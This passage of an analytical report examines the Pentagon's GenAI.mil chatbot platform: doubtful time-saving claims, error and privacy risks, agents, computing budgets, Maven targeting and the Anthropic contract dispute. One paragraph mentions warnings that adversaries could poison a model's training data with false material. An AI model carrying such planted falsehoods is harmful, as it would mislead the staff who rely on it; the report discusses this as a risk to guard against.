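In the Hudson Institute transcript, Michael makes the claim while speaking as an employee who must send Congress an annual report. The employee loads "all the papers" into the platform and gets a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Michael doesn't name a report or a team, or explain how the hours were counted. Rogelberg nevertheless presented the example as something already achieved, writing that according to Michael the technology "has cut down the time" these reports take.

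Cutting 200 hours to five is believable if most of that time went to reading source documents and writing. But Michael's example starts after someone has gathered the papers and ends with a draft. If gathering material, settling disagreements between offices and getting approval took 120 of the 200 hours, cutting the rest to five would leave 125, a saving of about 38% rather than 97.5%.

Those other steps can be slow. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) examined how the department handles its reports to Congress. Officials told GAO that the legislative affairs office could take three to six months to find the requirements in new legislation and assign them. It sometimes chose the wrong office, and one part of the department contested between a quarter and half of the assignments it received. Staff then copied details by hand between tracking systems that did not connect, and finished reports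 went around the department for review and signatures. A faster first draft would not have removed any of these delays, though some may be shorter now because the department was already reforming parts of the process.

GAO also found that the department had little data on the time and resources the process used, so Michael's figure of 200 hours is hard to check.

Reporting to Congress is an important task for the department. By its own count, it received 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal year 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal year 2020, including requests for briefings. An office that has lost staff still has to answer its share of them.

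For the department as a whole, though, the possible saving is small. If AI saved 195 hours on each of those 1,429 requirements, the total would be about 279,000 hours, or a year's work for around 140 people. Recurring reports from earlier years would add to that, but the department employs or contracts with about 3 million people. If the half a million near-daily users Mazol described each saved 15 minutes a day, they would save 125,000 hours a day and exceed the reports' total in less than three days. Whether GenAI.mil saves the department much time therefore depends mostly on small savings in routine work, which Michael's example doesn't cover.

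### The best report in five years

Jacob Glassman's story of the short-staffed team is about a real report, although he didn't identify it. According to DefenseScoop, he told the team to use GenAI.mil, and about a week later its members came back with what they called "the best report we've written in the past five years".

The story doesn't show how much time the team saved, because Glassman did not say how many people worked on the report or how long it had taken in earlier years. Five people working on it full-time for a week would have spent 200 hours, the same amount that Michael's hypothetical employee saves.

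The praise also came from the people who wrote the report, speaking to the boss who had told them to use the tool. They knew the earlier versions and may well have been right. But Glassman quoted none of the readers who matter, the members of Congress and their staff. The praise also doesn't show that the report was accurate, because a fluent, well-organised draft can still contain false statements.

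Glassman's story and Michael's example may not be separate evidence, either, because Michael could have been thinking of the same report. Glassman works in the research and engineering office that Michael runs, and he told the story seven weeks before the Hudson event.

Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. His point is fair for the department as a whole, where wars, staff cuts and new software all affect output at once, but much less persuasive for a single report that the same office writes every year.

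### How the department could test it

The department could test whether AI saves time by randomly choosing half of a group of annual reports to draft with AI and having staff write the rest as before. Everyone involved would log their hours, including time spent collecting documents, checking the model's statements against them and fixing mistakes that reviewers found later. If the logs left out checking time, AI would appear to save more time when people checked its work less.

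Subject experts would then look for errors in both sets without knowing which was which. Congressional staff, also unaware of which was which, could judge whether the reports answered Congress's questions. The comparison would also need to track length, because AI makes it easy to turn a 20-page report into a 40-page one, which moves some of the work from the writer to the reader.

Some reports may not be worth writing. Committee staff told GAO that they had no easy way to find reports the department had already delivered, partly because most had arrived on paper. If nobody consults a report, persuading Congress to drop the requirement would save the most time. Easier drafting could make that less likely, since officials would have less reason to complain.

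Anyone with the 2025 and 2026 editions of an annual report could make a rougher check, without a new experiment, by comparing their estimated costs. The department has had to print these on each report's front cover since 2011. The estimates depend on figures that the report's preparers enter, and they exclude department-wide review, where other offices might catch a model's mistakes. Even so, if AI had made drafting 40 times faster, the cost of preparing many reports should have fallen sharply.

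### Is there stronger evidence?

The most concrete numbers come from an Army help desk that supports soldiers and civilians using the large software systems that track the Army's budget and supplies (Deegan, 2026, *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration*). Users used to submit a request and wait for an analyst, who might have to search long manuals. They can now ask a chatbot first. Nothing in the article indicates that the chatbot runs on GenAI.mil, so the numbers are evidence about similar technology rather than the platform itself.

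For the budget system, the average time to resolve a request fell 29%, from one business day before the chatbot launched in January to 0.71 days in March. Deegan gives no comparison with a help desk that had no chatbot, so a quieter month or easier requests could explain part of the drop. If the average includes questions the chatbot answered instantly, it could also have fallen without analysts working any faster. The article doesn't report how often the answers were right. The 20% reductions it gives for requests and resolution times are targets, not results.

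Official claims about GenAI.mil itself are bigger and vaguer. The CDAO wrote in June that people were "cutting many tasks from months to days" but named none of the tasks. At Fort Bragg, the platform's task force joined two Army units to reduce workflows "from days to minutes", according to a LinkedIn post from Michael's office that ExecutiveGov relayed. When Grok arrived on 31 August, the department promised "immediate productivity gains", as Lopez reported the next day, but it was too early for anyone to have measured them.

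Google sponsored AFCEA's article *GenAI.mil* and has an obvious interest in whether the platform saves time. In the article, Jonathan Hudgins, a Google employee and Air Force reserve officer, estimates that service members spend two to three hours a day on administrative tasks. He says that GenAI.mil is "chipping away" at those hours but not by how much.

Michael told the Hudson audience that the department does case studies and circulates them. He said they cover "what are the things people are using it for", so they would be more useful for spreading ideas than for measuring results. An independent audit would be more convincing. On 29 June the department's inspector general announced a *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), but the title suggests it will check whether officials acted on earlier advice rather than study GenAI.mil's effects.

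Rogelberg cites analysts who found that in other workplaces AI saves workers up to an hour a day but has raised productivity modestly or not at all, which they attribute to adoption still being too low. People may also lose the saved time to checking, or spend it on work that doesn't show up in output. AFCEA reported that the Navy department's chief data and AI officer and its chief technology officer have signed a memo on using the saved time for mission work. That is a sensible aim, but someone first has to establish how much time people are saving.

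### What users think of it

Opinions were divided in December. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that Gemini's answers read more naturally than those of earlier tools and called it "one of the better, if not the best" models the department had supplied. Another defense official said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the platform until someone explained which tasks it was for.

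The lack of formal training was a common complaint. Free courses were available, but DefenseScoop's sources said the Pentagon had yet to release formal training or comprehensive guides. Some personnel also worried that troops who let AI write their paperwork would never learn to do it themselves.

Later accounts are more positive, though some come from people with a reason to promote AI. Glassman said in April that he had used the platform every day for five months and had never regretted it. The U.S. Army's *How AI augments, not replaces the Army professional*, a first-person article on Army public relations, describes merging templates with new information in a crisis, then needing only minutes to polish the result. The writer doesn't always agree with the AI but finds it useful for ideas and for searching regulations.

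Schaeffer's review is more informative because it covers both what worked and what failed. He had co-written an early assessment of the platform, and by spring he found better models, image generation and signs that the developers had listened to users. The platform analysed data quickly and handled basic text well, but it regularly failed when he asked for finished documents, especially ones with tables or particular fonts. It was also slower than the chatbots people use at home.

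In one of Schaeffer's examples, a user uploads a PDF of survey results and asks for them as a spreadsheet. The model could organise the results, but the platform could not produce a spreadsheet file, so the user often had to copy the text out and build the spreadsheet by hand, which reduced the time saved. A test that measured time only until the model answered would miss that work. ChatGPT and Grok may have removed some of these obstacles when they became available in August, after Schaeffer wrote his review.

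## What can go wrong at this scale, and what safeguards exist?

The most likely harm from GenAI.mil is that a false statement gets into an official document because nobody checked it. Staff may also enter information that the platform isn't cleared to hold, or build agents that repeat a mistake many times. The department's safeguards do more to protect data than to catch errors.

### False statements in official documents

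Language models write by choosing likely next words, so they can cite regulations that sound right but don't exist. Error rates vary widely by task. A model may be almost perfect on well-known facts but much worse on the fourth amendment to a maintenance contract, so its score on a public test is a poor guide to how well it handles the Pentagon's paperwork. The department could measure errors on its own documents, but The Next Web noted in June that the department had published no such figures.

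Even a low error rate matters in a long document. Suppose a draft report makes 100 factual statements, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, the chance falls to just under 10%. If the 1,429 reports and briefings that Congress required in fiscal year 2020 were all like this one, about 900 would contain an error without review, and about 140 with it. The 1% rate is only an illustration, but checking would have a large effect at any similar rate.

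Grounding answers in uploaded files or web pages prevents some of these errors. A model given the current travel regulation has less need to rely on whatever version was in its training data, and its citations let the user check the answer. But the search may miss a paragraph containing an exception, or the user may have uploaded last year's edition. The model can also cite a real passage that doesn't support its claim, and a reader who doesn't open the citation won't notice.

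Web pages can also introduce errors, because anyone can publish one. In December a defense official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil appeared to draw on stored copies of web pages by default, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could turn the setting off, but the official thought the average user wouldn't know to look for it. Google sent DefenseScoop a document about how it curates its index but did not answer specific questions.

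"Catastrophic" is too strong. For a question about last month's events, a web page with a date on it is usually better than what the model learned in training, much of which came from web text anyway. The complaint is fair for work that must rest on verified sources, where an analyst would do better to upload the approved documents and turn off web access.

Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran, raised a related concern about training data, which he called "a black box". Users don't know who wrote the material a model learned from or whether anyone checked it for military accuracy. Saltsman's company, EdgeRunner AI, sells AI systems to the military, so he has a commercial interest in such doubts. DefenseScoop reported in February that others had warned an adversary could "poison" training data with false material. These are warnings about possible problems, not reports of incidents on GenAI.mil.

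### Sensitive information

Users could easily leak information through GenAI.mil while trying to get better answers. Chatbots tend to do better with more context, and Saltsman said people naturally paste in too much, including planning details, internal emails and tactics. Someone tidying up a briefing might include a paragraph, forgetting that it came from a classified document. That would be a security violation, because the platform's clearance for controlled unclassified information doesn't cover classified material.

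GenAI.mil also reduces an older risk, since troops who had been putting their paperwork into public chatbots now have an approved alternative.

Rules and filters are less useful against the danger Olness warned of, in which harmless entries reveal a secret when combined. A filter that scanned each file would find nothing wrong, because each file is allowed. The sensitive information appears only in the AI's answer, and the user may not recognise that it is sensitive.

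GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance*, published in March 2026, describes a similar risk for personal data. Twelve experts convened by GAO identified ten privacy risks from AI, including its ability to combine scattered facts about a person and infer private details such as health, finances or location.

That matters more now that Marines may enter many kinds of personal information, though still not health records. A clerk might upload a Marine's leave dates, missed fitness tests and claims for travel to a city with a large military hospital. The model could infer from these that the Marine is seriously ill, even though the clerk never entered a health record.

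GAO's experts also warned that data can be hard to remove from AI systems once collected. GenAI.mil saves conversations, so a Social Security number that a clerk enters may remain in the chat long after the task is finished. In December, several service members asked who could see their queries, and some wanted clearer guidance on how long the platform would keep them.

### When staff stop checking

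People tend to check AI output less when they rarely find errors. An analyst whose first fifty AI summaries were accurate has little reason to open the source document for the fifty-first. A chatbot's friendly manner can also increase trust. A reservist told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil "feels like a friend" but warned that its answers are not always true.

Checking also takes time that the office may have hoped to save. If each statement takes ten minutes to verify, a report with 100 statements would take nearly 17 hours to check, more than three times the five hours in Michael's example of a report to Congress. An office that turned to AI because it lost staff may be least able to spare those hours.

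Some evidence suggests that workers are already wary of AI. Rogelberg cites a survey by WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, in which only 9% of workers said they trusted AI for complex tasks. But people who distrust a tool can still approve its draft when a deadline is close. The department could test how well its staff check drafts by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many they catch.

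Some office paperwork affects people's safety. DefenseScoop's sources wondered whether troops should use AI for the risk assessment worksheets that units prepare before rifle practice, or for weather analyses for drone flights. They also asked who would be to blame if an uncaught mistake injured someone. A rifle range worksheet can be unclassified, so restricting the platform to unclassified work doesn't prevent such uses.

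### Agents that act on mistakes

When a chatbot makes a mistake, the user can notice it before acting on the answer. An agent may carry the mistake into the next step of a task, and colleagues who use the same agent get the same mistake. If a sergeant builds an agent around an out-of-date template and 40 people each use it once a week, the unit has 160 faulty reports after four weeks. Because the reports all match, a reader may mistake the error for the correct format.

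At the June Hudson Institute event where Michael spoke, Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of wireless technology organisations, said that a language model the government had installed to meet cybersecurity requirements was stripping attachments from emails sent to him. The senders hadn't realised the files were missing. This is one person's account and isn't about GenAI.mil, but it illustrates how an automated mistake can continue when the software doesn't alert anyone.

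GenAI.mil's agents were safer in the spring partly because they could do little. Silas Schaeffer's agent could not email its own news brief, so a person had to handle the brief before it reached anyone else. Removing those limits would make agents more useful but would also remove that check, unless the department required a person to approve actions such as sending a message or changing a record.

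The department can't realistically have experts examine every agent that staff have built. It could start with the ones that many people use, since an error in those would affect the most people.

### Rules, monitoring and training

Beyond a ban on uploading personal data, users had little guidance in December. The site had a section on policies and terms of use, but the reservist felt that users were left to find the explanations they needed. Michael's office did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions. By June, Michael was saying that "the policies are written out clearly", according to DefenseScoop.

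In its January message, the Marine Corps was clear about what information Marines could not enter. Such rules protect data, but they don't help a clerk decide whether AI-generated text is true. A useful rule would require whoever signs a document to check every figure, date and legal citation against its source.

Security testing is similarly limited, because a system that is very hard to break into can still give wrong answers, such as an incorrect travel allowance. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the platform only after months of this testing, which suggests that the department took data protection seriously.

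The department can monitor use through login records and saved conversations, which could help security staff trace a leak. These records are less useful for finding out whether someone checked an answer, because verifying a claim in a printed manual leaves no trace on the platform.

Training could fill some of these gaps, but only 50,000 people had signed up by June, and some of them may not have finished a course. Even if all of them were near-daily users, they would make up only a tenth of Mazol's half million. Training should cover the web data setting, for example, because people can't change a setting they don't know exists.

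### Is it like a web browser?

At Hudson, Michael compared GenAI.mil to a web browser. He said people can use a browser to search for things the department doesn't want them to, and the department has policies against that. "You could do the same thing with AI. It's not that different."

The comparison works for deliberate misuse. An employee can paste a sensitive document into a web form as easily as into a chatbot, and the department needs rules and monitoring for both. It also has long experience with millions of people using the web at work.

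The comparison with a web browser works much less well for errors. A browser shows a page that someone else wrote, often with a name and a date, and the employee decides what to take from it. GenAI.mil writes text that the employee may submit, and it can mix several sources with claims that come from none of them. An employee can follow every rule on the site and still get a false statement, so a policy against misuse can't prevent these errors.

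Michael was also talking about average employees rather than combat troops, which is a reasonable argument for lighter controls on most tasks. A badly written job description does little damage, and someone will probably correct it. The argument is weaker for the rifle range worksheet or a contract that commits the government to the wrong terms.

### Outside reviews

GAO's March report examined guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI policy for federal agencies, and did not review GenAI.mil itself. GAO's experts had raised ten challenges, such as a shortage of skilled staff, and GAO found that the guidance did not fully address eight of them. The guidance also did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. GAO made two recommendations to close these gaps, and OMB did not comment on the draft.

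The report still matters to the Pentagon because OMB offers departments little advice on specific privacy risks. OMB had told agencies to update their internal AI policies, including those on privacy, by 29 December 2025. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce 20 days before that deadline.

In June, the DoW Office of Inspector General announced a follow-up on open recommendations from five earlier evaluations. Two of those evaluations concern quantum technologies, and the others cover language technology in intelligence agencies, the CDAO's governance of AI, and Maven, a military AI program. The review will take place partly in Michael's office, but the memo announcing it does not mention GenAI.mil.

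The evaluation of the CDAO, the most relevant of the five, found that the office was overdue on required work, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's release (2024). The department already had this governance problem a year before GenAI.mil opened, so the platform didn't cause it. The inspector general can still revise the follow-up's objective to include GenAI.mil.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from past AI purchases. The review covered 13 acquisitions, some of them at the Pentagon, and found that key agencies weren't doing this systematically, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Such records would be useful for a platform with three suppliers. For example, if testers found that Gemini often misread tables, they could test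 ChatGPT and Grok on the same tables.

A Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Reports from suppliers could reveal problems that affect every customer, but only the department can find out how often its own staff submit false statements.

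### Computing capacity and AI Arsenal

Every prompt uses computing power, and an agent that works through a task in ten steps may use far more than a single question. If demand exceeds supply, people wait longer for answers or the department has to limit use. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said at the DefenseTalks conference in September, according to Harper. Stanley added that the shortage affected the whole industry, so the department can't easily avoid it by changing suppliers.

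The department's largest response is AI Arsenal, for which it requested $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027, about 2% of its proposed $1.45 trillion budget. The money would pay for AI supercomputers and highly secure data centers at several sites, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The department wants these to replace scattered clusters of AI chips.

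AI Arsenal would probably do little for GenAI.mil directly. Michael said the department needs its own data centers because secret and top secret work can't run on an ordinary commercial cloud, but GenAI.mil handles unclassified work with commercial products. New government data centers might free some capacity if they took over other work, but GenAI.mil would still depend mainly on commercial computing power.

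The request also depends partly on money that Congress has not approved. The budget assumed $350 billion from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax measures by simple majority, and AI Arsenal was to receive some of it. A $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" depends entirely on reconciliation, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. It is unclear whether the $4.2 billion is part of AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion.

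Michael said in June that without the $350 billion package the department would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast", MeriTalk reported. Congress has so far offered much less. House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defense in July, and the Senate held no vote on a plan before the midterm elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026). The annual defense policy bills don't address the package either, Federal Budget IQ noted.

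In November, Trump urged Republicans to pass the full amount before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

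Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports Rogers's remark and describes a partial alternative, a Senate spending bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, with priority for missile defense, drones and munitions. AI Arsenal may get a share, but computing isn't among those priorities.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for long-term needs with one-time money. It notes that the department had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them. New data centers could therefore take a long time to appear even if the full package passed. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House's defense spending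 bill would add another step by requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases.

Stanley suggests using models no larger than each task requires, which needs no new buildings. A small model can probably reformat a memo as well as a large one, but it may make more mistakes with a complicated contract. The department would need to measure error rates on its own work to know where it can safely use the smaller model.

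## What does the user count say about AI in combat?

The count of 1.5 million users is almost no guide to AI in combat, because nearly all of those people were using an office tool. The military relies on other systems for operations, chiefly the Maven Smart System, which had just over 100,000 users in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the language model inside Maven was reportedly Anthropic's Claude, which GenAI.mil has never offered. People associate the count with combat largely because Michael gave it in May on a panel about lethal AI.

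### Three levels of use

According to the War Department story, Michael told the Tampa audience that the department uses AI at three levels: the enterprise (its offices and business functions), intelligence and warfighting. He called warfighting the most important. His remarks at the Hudson Institute three weeks later include an example of each. In an office, an employee asks a chatbot to write a job description. In intelligence, software searches decades of satellite images and flags anomalies for an analyst. In warfighting, software works out the best moment to strike a target, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces.

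GenAI.mil belongs to the first level because it runs on the unclassified network, and the satellite images and targets in the other two examples would normally be classified. A planner in a combat command may well use GenAI.mil for office work, such as editing an unclassified memo, and would then be counted among the 1.5 million users.

Inside Unmanned Systems describes the levels differently, with a bottom layer that gathers data from sensors, a middle layer that brings useful information to analysts, and a top layer that gives decision tools to troops. Office work has no layer of its own. The department's version is probably closer to what Michael meant, because at Hudson he again listed enterprise, intelligence and warfighting uses. Anyone who combined the trade report's layers with the department's user count could mistake 1.5 million office users for the bottom layer of a targeting system.

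### Drones, Iran and autonomous weapons

Most of the panel was about weapons and the companies that make them. Michael's example of autonomous AI was the Drone Dominance Program, which has $1.1 billion to buy 200,000 small, lethal drones by 2027. That is $5,500 per drone if all the money is spent on drones. Michael said that units used to buy drones in small batches, and that manufacturers on the approved list had little reason to improve their products because a change could mean recertifying and losing their place. Companies now compete in stages called gauntlets. Those that do well get more money at each stage but must meet tougher requirements, including using more American parts.

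The program is mainly a new way of buying hardware, and autonomy is only part of it. One of its drones, the Neros Archer, is a first-person-view model, a type that soldiers normally fly by watching its camera feed. So the number of drones bought doesn't show how many can find or attack a target without a pilot.

Michael also said that Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, had "compressed years' worth of advancement into two months" in how quickly the military could gather intelligence, move it into decision tools, coordinate with allies and strike. He gave no measurement, but others have given figures for strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K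 personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages 342 a day.

These figures support the claim that the campaign was fast. They don't separate the effect of the software from the effect of having many aircraft and missiles in the region, or show how many of the targets were the right ones.

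Michael called the debate over autonomous weapons "a little ideological" and said it "should be more practical." He said that some final decisions need human supervision but that certain defensive systems must act without waiting for a person. His examples were clearing mines, intercepting missiles from space and firing lasers at a swarm of drones.

In all three examples a machine destroys another weapon, and in the last two a person could easily be too slow. These are good reasons to use automatic defences, but they don't help much with the harder question of whether software should ever decide to attack people. Even a defensive laser needs limits on where and when it can fire, because it could mistake a civilian aircraft for a drone.

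### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to troops. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, eight years before its Gemini became the model most of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million users were using. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which puts information from satellites, drones, radar and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

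In the department's public demonstrations, an image-recognition model finds a possible target in a video or satellite image and draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst can check the label. A user then selects the target, and the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

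Staff used to move this information by hand among eight or nine systems, Stanley said in March. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq war team of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. An exercise is easier, though, than a war in which the enemy hides and jams signals.

Palantir says Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. The table compares the reported user counts with what that rate would produce, starting from 20,000 users in May 2025.

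| Date | Reported users | Users if the number doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | 20,000 |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | 50,000 |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | 127,000 |

James Mazol, who gave the two figures for 2026, linked the latest growth to the war: "Then [Operation] Epic Fury kicks off, and now we're up to over 100,000." Yet Maven grew no faster after January than before, unless the true September figure was well above 100,000. The war may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but Maven was already spreading quickly before the war and before GenAI.mil opened.

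In September, the number of Maven users was equal to about 6% of the 1.7 million people who had tried GenAI.mil. Many Maven users are probably in both counts, since targeting officers also write emails and evaluations.

Maven's user count is a better guide to military use than GenAI.mil's, but what it measures is becoming less clear. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the department is extending the system to logistics, supply chains, unit readiness and budgets. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise* (Vincent, 2026) describes an expansion of licences that took effect on 1 October, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has since opened the system to all its commands. Maven's count may soon include analysts checking ammunition spending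 as well as people choosing what to bomb, without distinguishing between them.

In a March memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. He promised "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Critics worry that the commitment makes the military dependent on one private company for critical data.

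### Who chooses the targets?

At Hudson in June, Michael said that "target lists are developed independently of AI" by a group that specialises in the work. He said AI helps decide when to strike a target that a person has selected, which can save resources and prevent attacks on friendly forces.

Stavroula Pabst, a reporter for the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, then asked how the department was limiting harm to civilians. She said she understood that the military had used Claude about 1,000 times in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. She may have been thinking of the 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help, which is a different measure. Michael said he couldn't discuss how the military was using AI, and he did not explain how the department protects civilians. He repeated his point about target lists and described routine work such as drafting orders for approval and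 repositioning supplies.

When the interviewer, Dan Patt, said this sounded like a lot of paperwork, Michael replied that the department was in the "very early stages" of adopting AI and used it for drudgery rather than judgment. Three weeks earlier, Michael had spoken of years of progress in two months. The two statements could both be true if the department had started from almost nothing, but Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, was already nine years old.

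Michael's statement about target lists may be true in a narrow sense, since a staff could have drawn up the main list before the war and used AI only to schedule the strikes. But the statement doesn't fit everything Maven is built to do, because its image-recognition models find and label possible targets. Someone who picks from objects that software has marked still makes the decision, but not independently of AI. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) raises a similar concern that automated analysis can shape decisions even when people remain in the loop.

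Language models in Maven also do more than "drudgery." Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action, which both require judgment. Batir and the demonstrations describe what the system can do, so they don't show how staff chose any particular target in Iran.

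The speed of the campaign makes the quality of human review important. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had far longer than that for each target, because many teams could work at once and planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance. But if, as an illustration, 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, the military would have struck 130 wrong targets. The time spent on each review would therefore be a more useful figure than the number of users.

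### What special operations leaders asked for

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, was more cautious than Michael. Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reports that he told a conference troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He believes AI could determine which targets to hit, but wants people to be confident first that it will deliver violence only where they intend. Building that confidence requires testing, and GenAI.mil's user count doesn't help with that.

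Two of his colleagues talked about less dangerous work. Melissa Johnson, the command's top acquisition official, wanted AI to reduce the mental effort troops spend on mundane tasks, and Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, its top enlisted official, thought AI was suited to administrative work. GenAI.mil can already help with some of these tasks.

GenAI.mil can't do much of what officials at SOF Week said their units need in the field. Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026) reports that the officials want models small enough to run far from any network, where GenAI.mil doesn't work. They also want software that gets different types of drones to work together, and tools that understand spoken commands, since an operator on a mission may have no free hand for typing.

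Rob McClintock, an intelligence program manager, says special operations units already use generative AI "heavily" to allocate resources and deploy forces, and are starting to explore it for tactical operations. They are also looking at agents that can plan, revise and carry out a strategy. If an agent can act on its own plan, Bradley's condition becomes much harder to satisfy, because testers have to consider every plan it might make.

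### Commercial models on classified networks

In early May 2026 the department announced agreements to use the products of eight companies on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. The release also gave GenAI.mil's user count, presenting office adoption alongside classified AI, as Michael did in Tampa two and a half weeks later.

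The agreements don't mean that all these companies' models were soon helping to plan strikes. Some of the companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and connecting a model to a secret network takes a lot of work, as Michael has said. CSIS found it unclear which of the new models, if any, would become available in Maven.

Until then the department had relied on Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Maven had used Claude for its language functions, and the military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran and in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

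### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons began in January 2026, when Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and the company refused, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion. In early March the department formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

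Michael argues that elected institutions, rather than a supplier, should decide what the military may do. He said at Hudson that the department doesn't carry out domestic surveillance and that the law already forbids it. He also recalled asking Anthropic's leaders about scenarios involving autonomous weapons. He said they accepted a laser against a drone swarm and a minesweeper that destroys mines by itself, but were unsure about automatically intercepting a hypersonic missile aimed at an American city. He argued that nobody could list every such case in advance. He also said that Anthropic had questioned the use of its software in the Maduro raid, which made him fear that a built-in restriction could stop the model working during a war.

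Anthropic argues that the department punished it for refusing to remove safety limits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company has said the department contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

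The two sides disagree more about who has the final say than about surveillance. Michael's argument is weaker on surveillance, because a ban on something the department never does should barely restrict it. His argument is stronger on autonomous weapons, where an unclear limit could cause a dangerous delay, although his account of the scenarios is only one side's memory of a negotiation. The department could have dealt with that danger by changing suppliers. Declaring Anthropic a security risk went further by also affecting its business with other military contractors.

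The courts have split on this. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had retaliated unlawfully and denied Anthropic constitutional due process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). Lin blocked the wider penalties but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

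On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing on 19 May, she had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach", Newsday reported.

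On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Michael said that the department had already moved two-thirds or more of its work with Claude to other models by June, and that it would always keep two or three suppliers.

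### Does an office chatbot prepare people for war?

Officials have offered no data on whether using GenAI.mil changes how people use AI in operations, so any answer is an inference from how the two kinds of system work and spread.

There are reasons to expect some effect. Two of Maven's tools closely resemble functions of GenAI.mil. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with particular information and tools. An officer who has built an agent for after-action reports would probably learn Agent Studio faster. Michael also told the Hudson audience that simple uses of AI in the combatant commands would grow more sophisticated "as we get more familiar and have the right policies in place". He was talking about the commands' own experience, though, not that of office staff.

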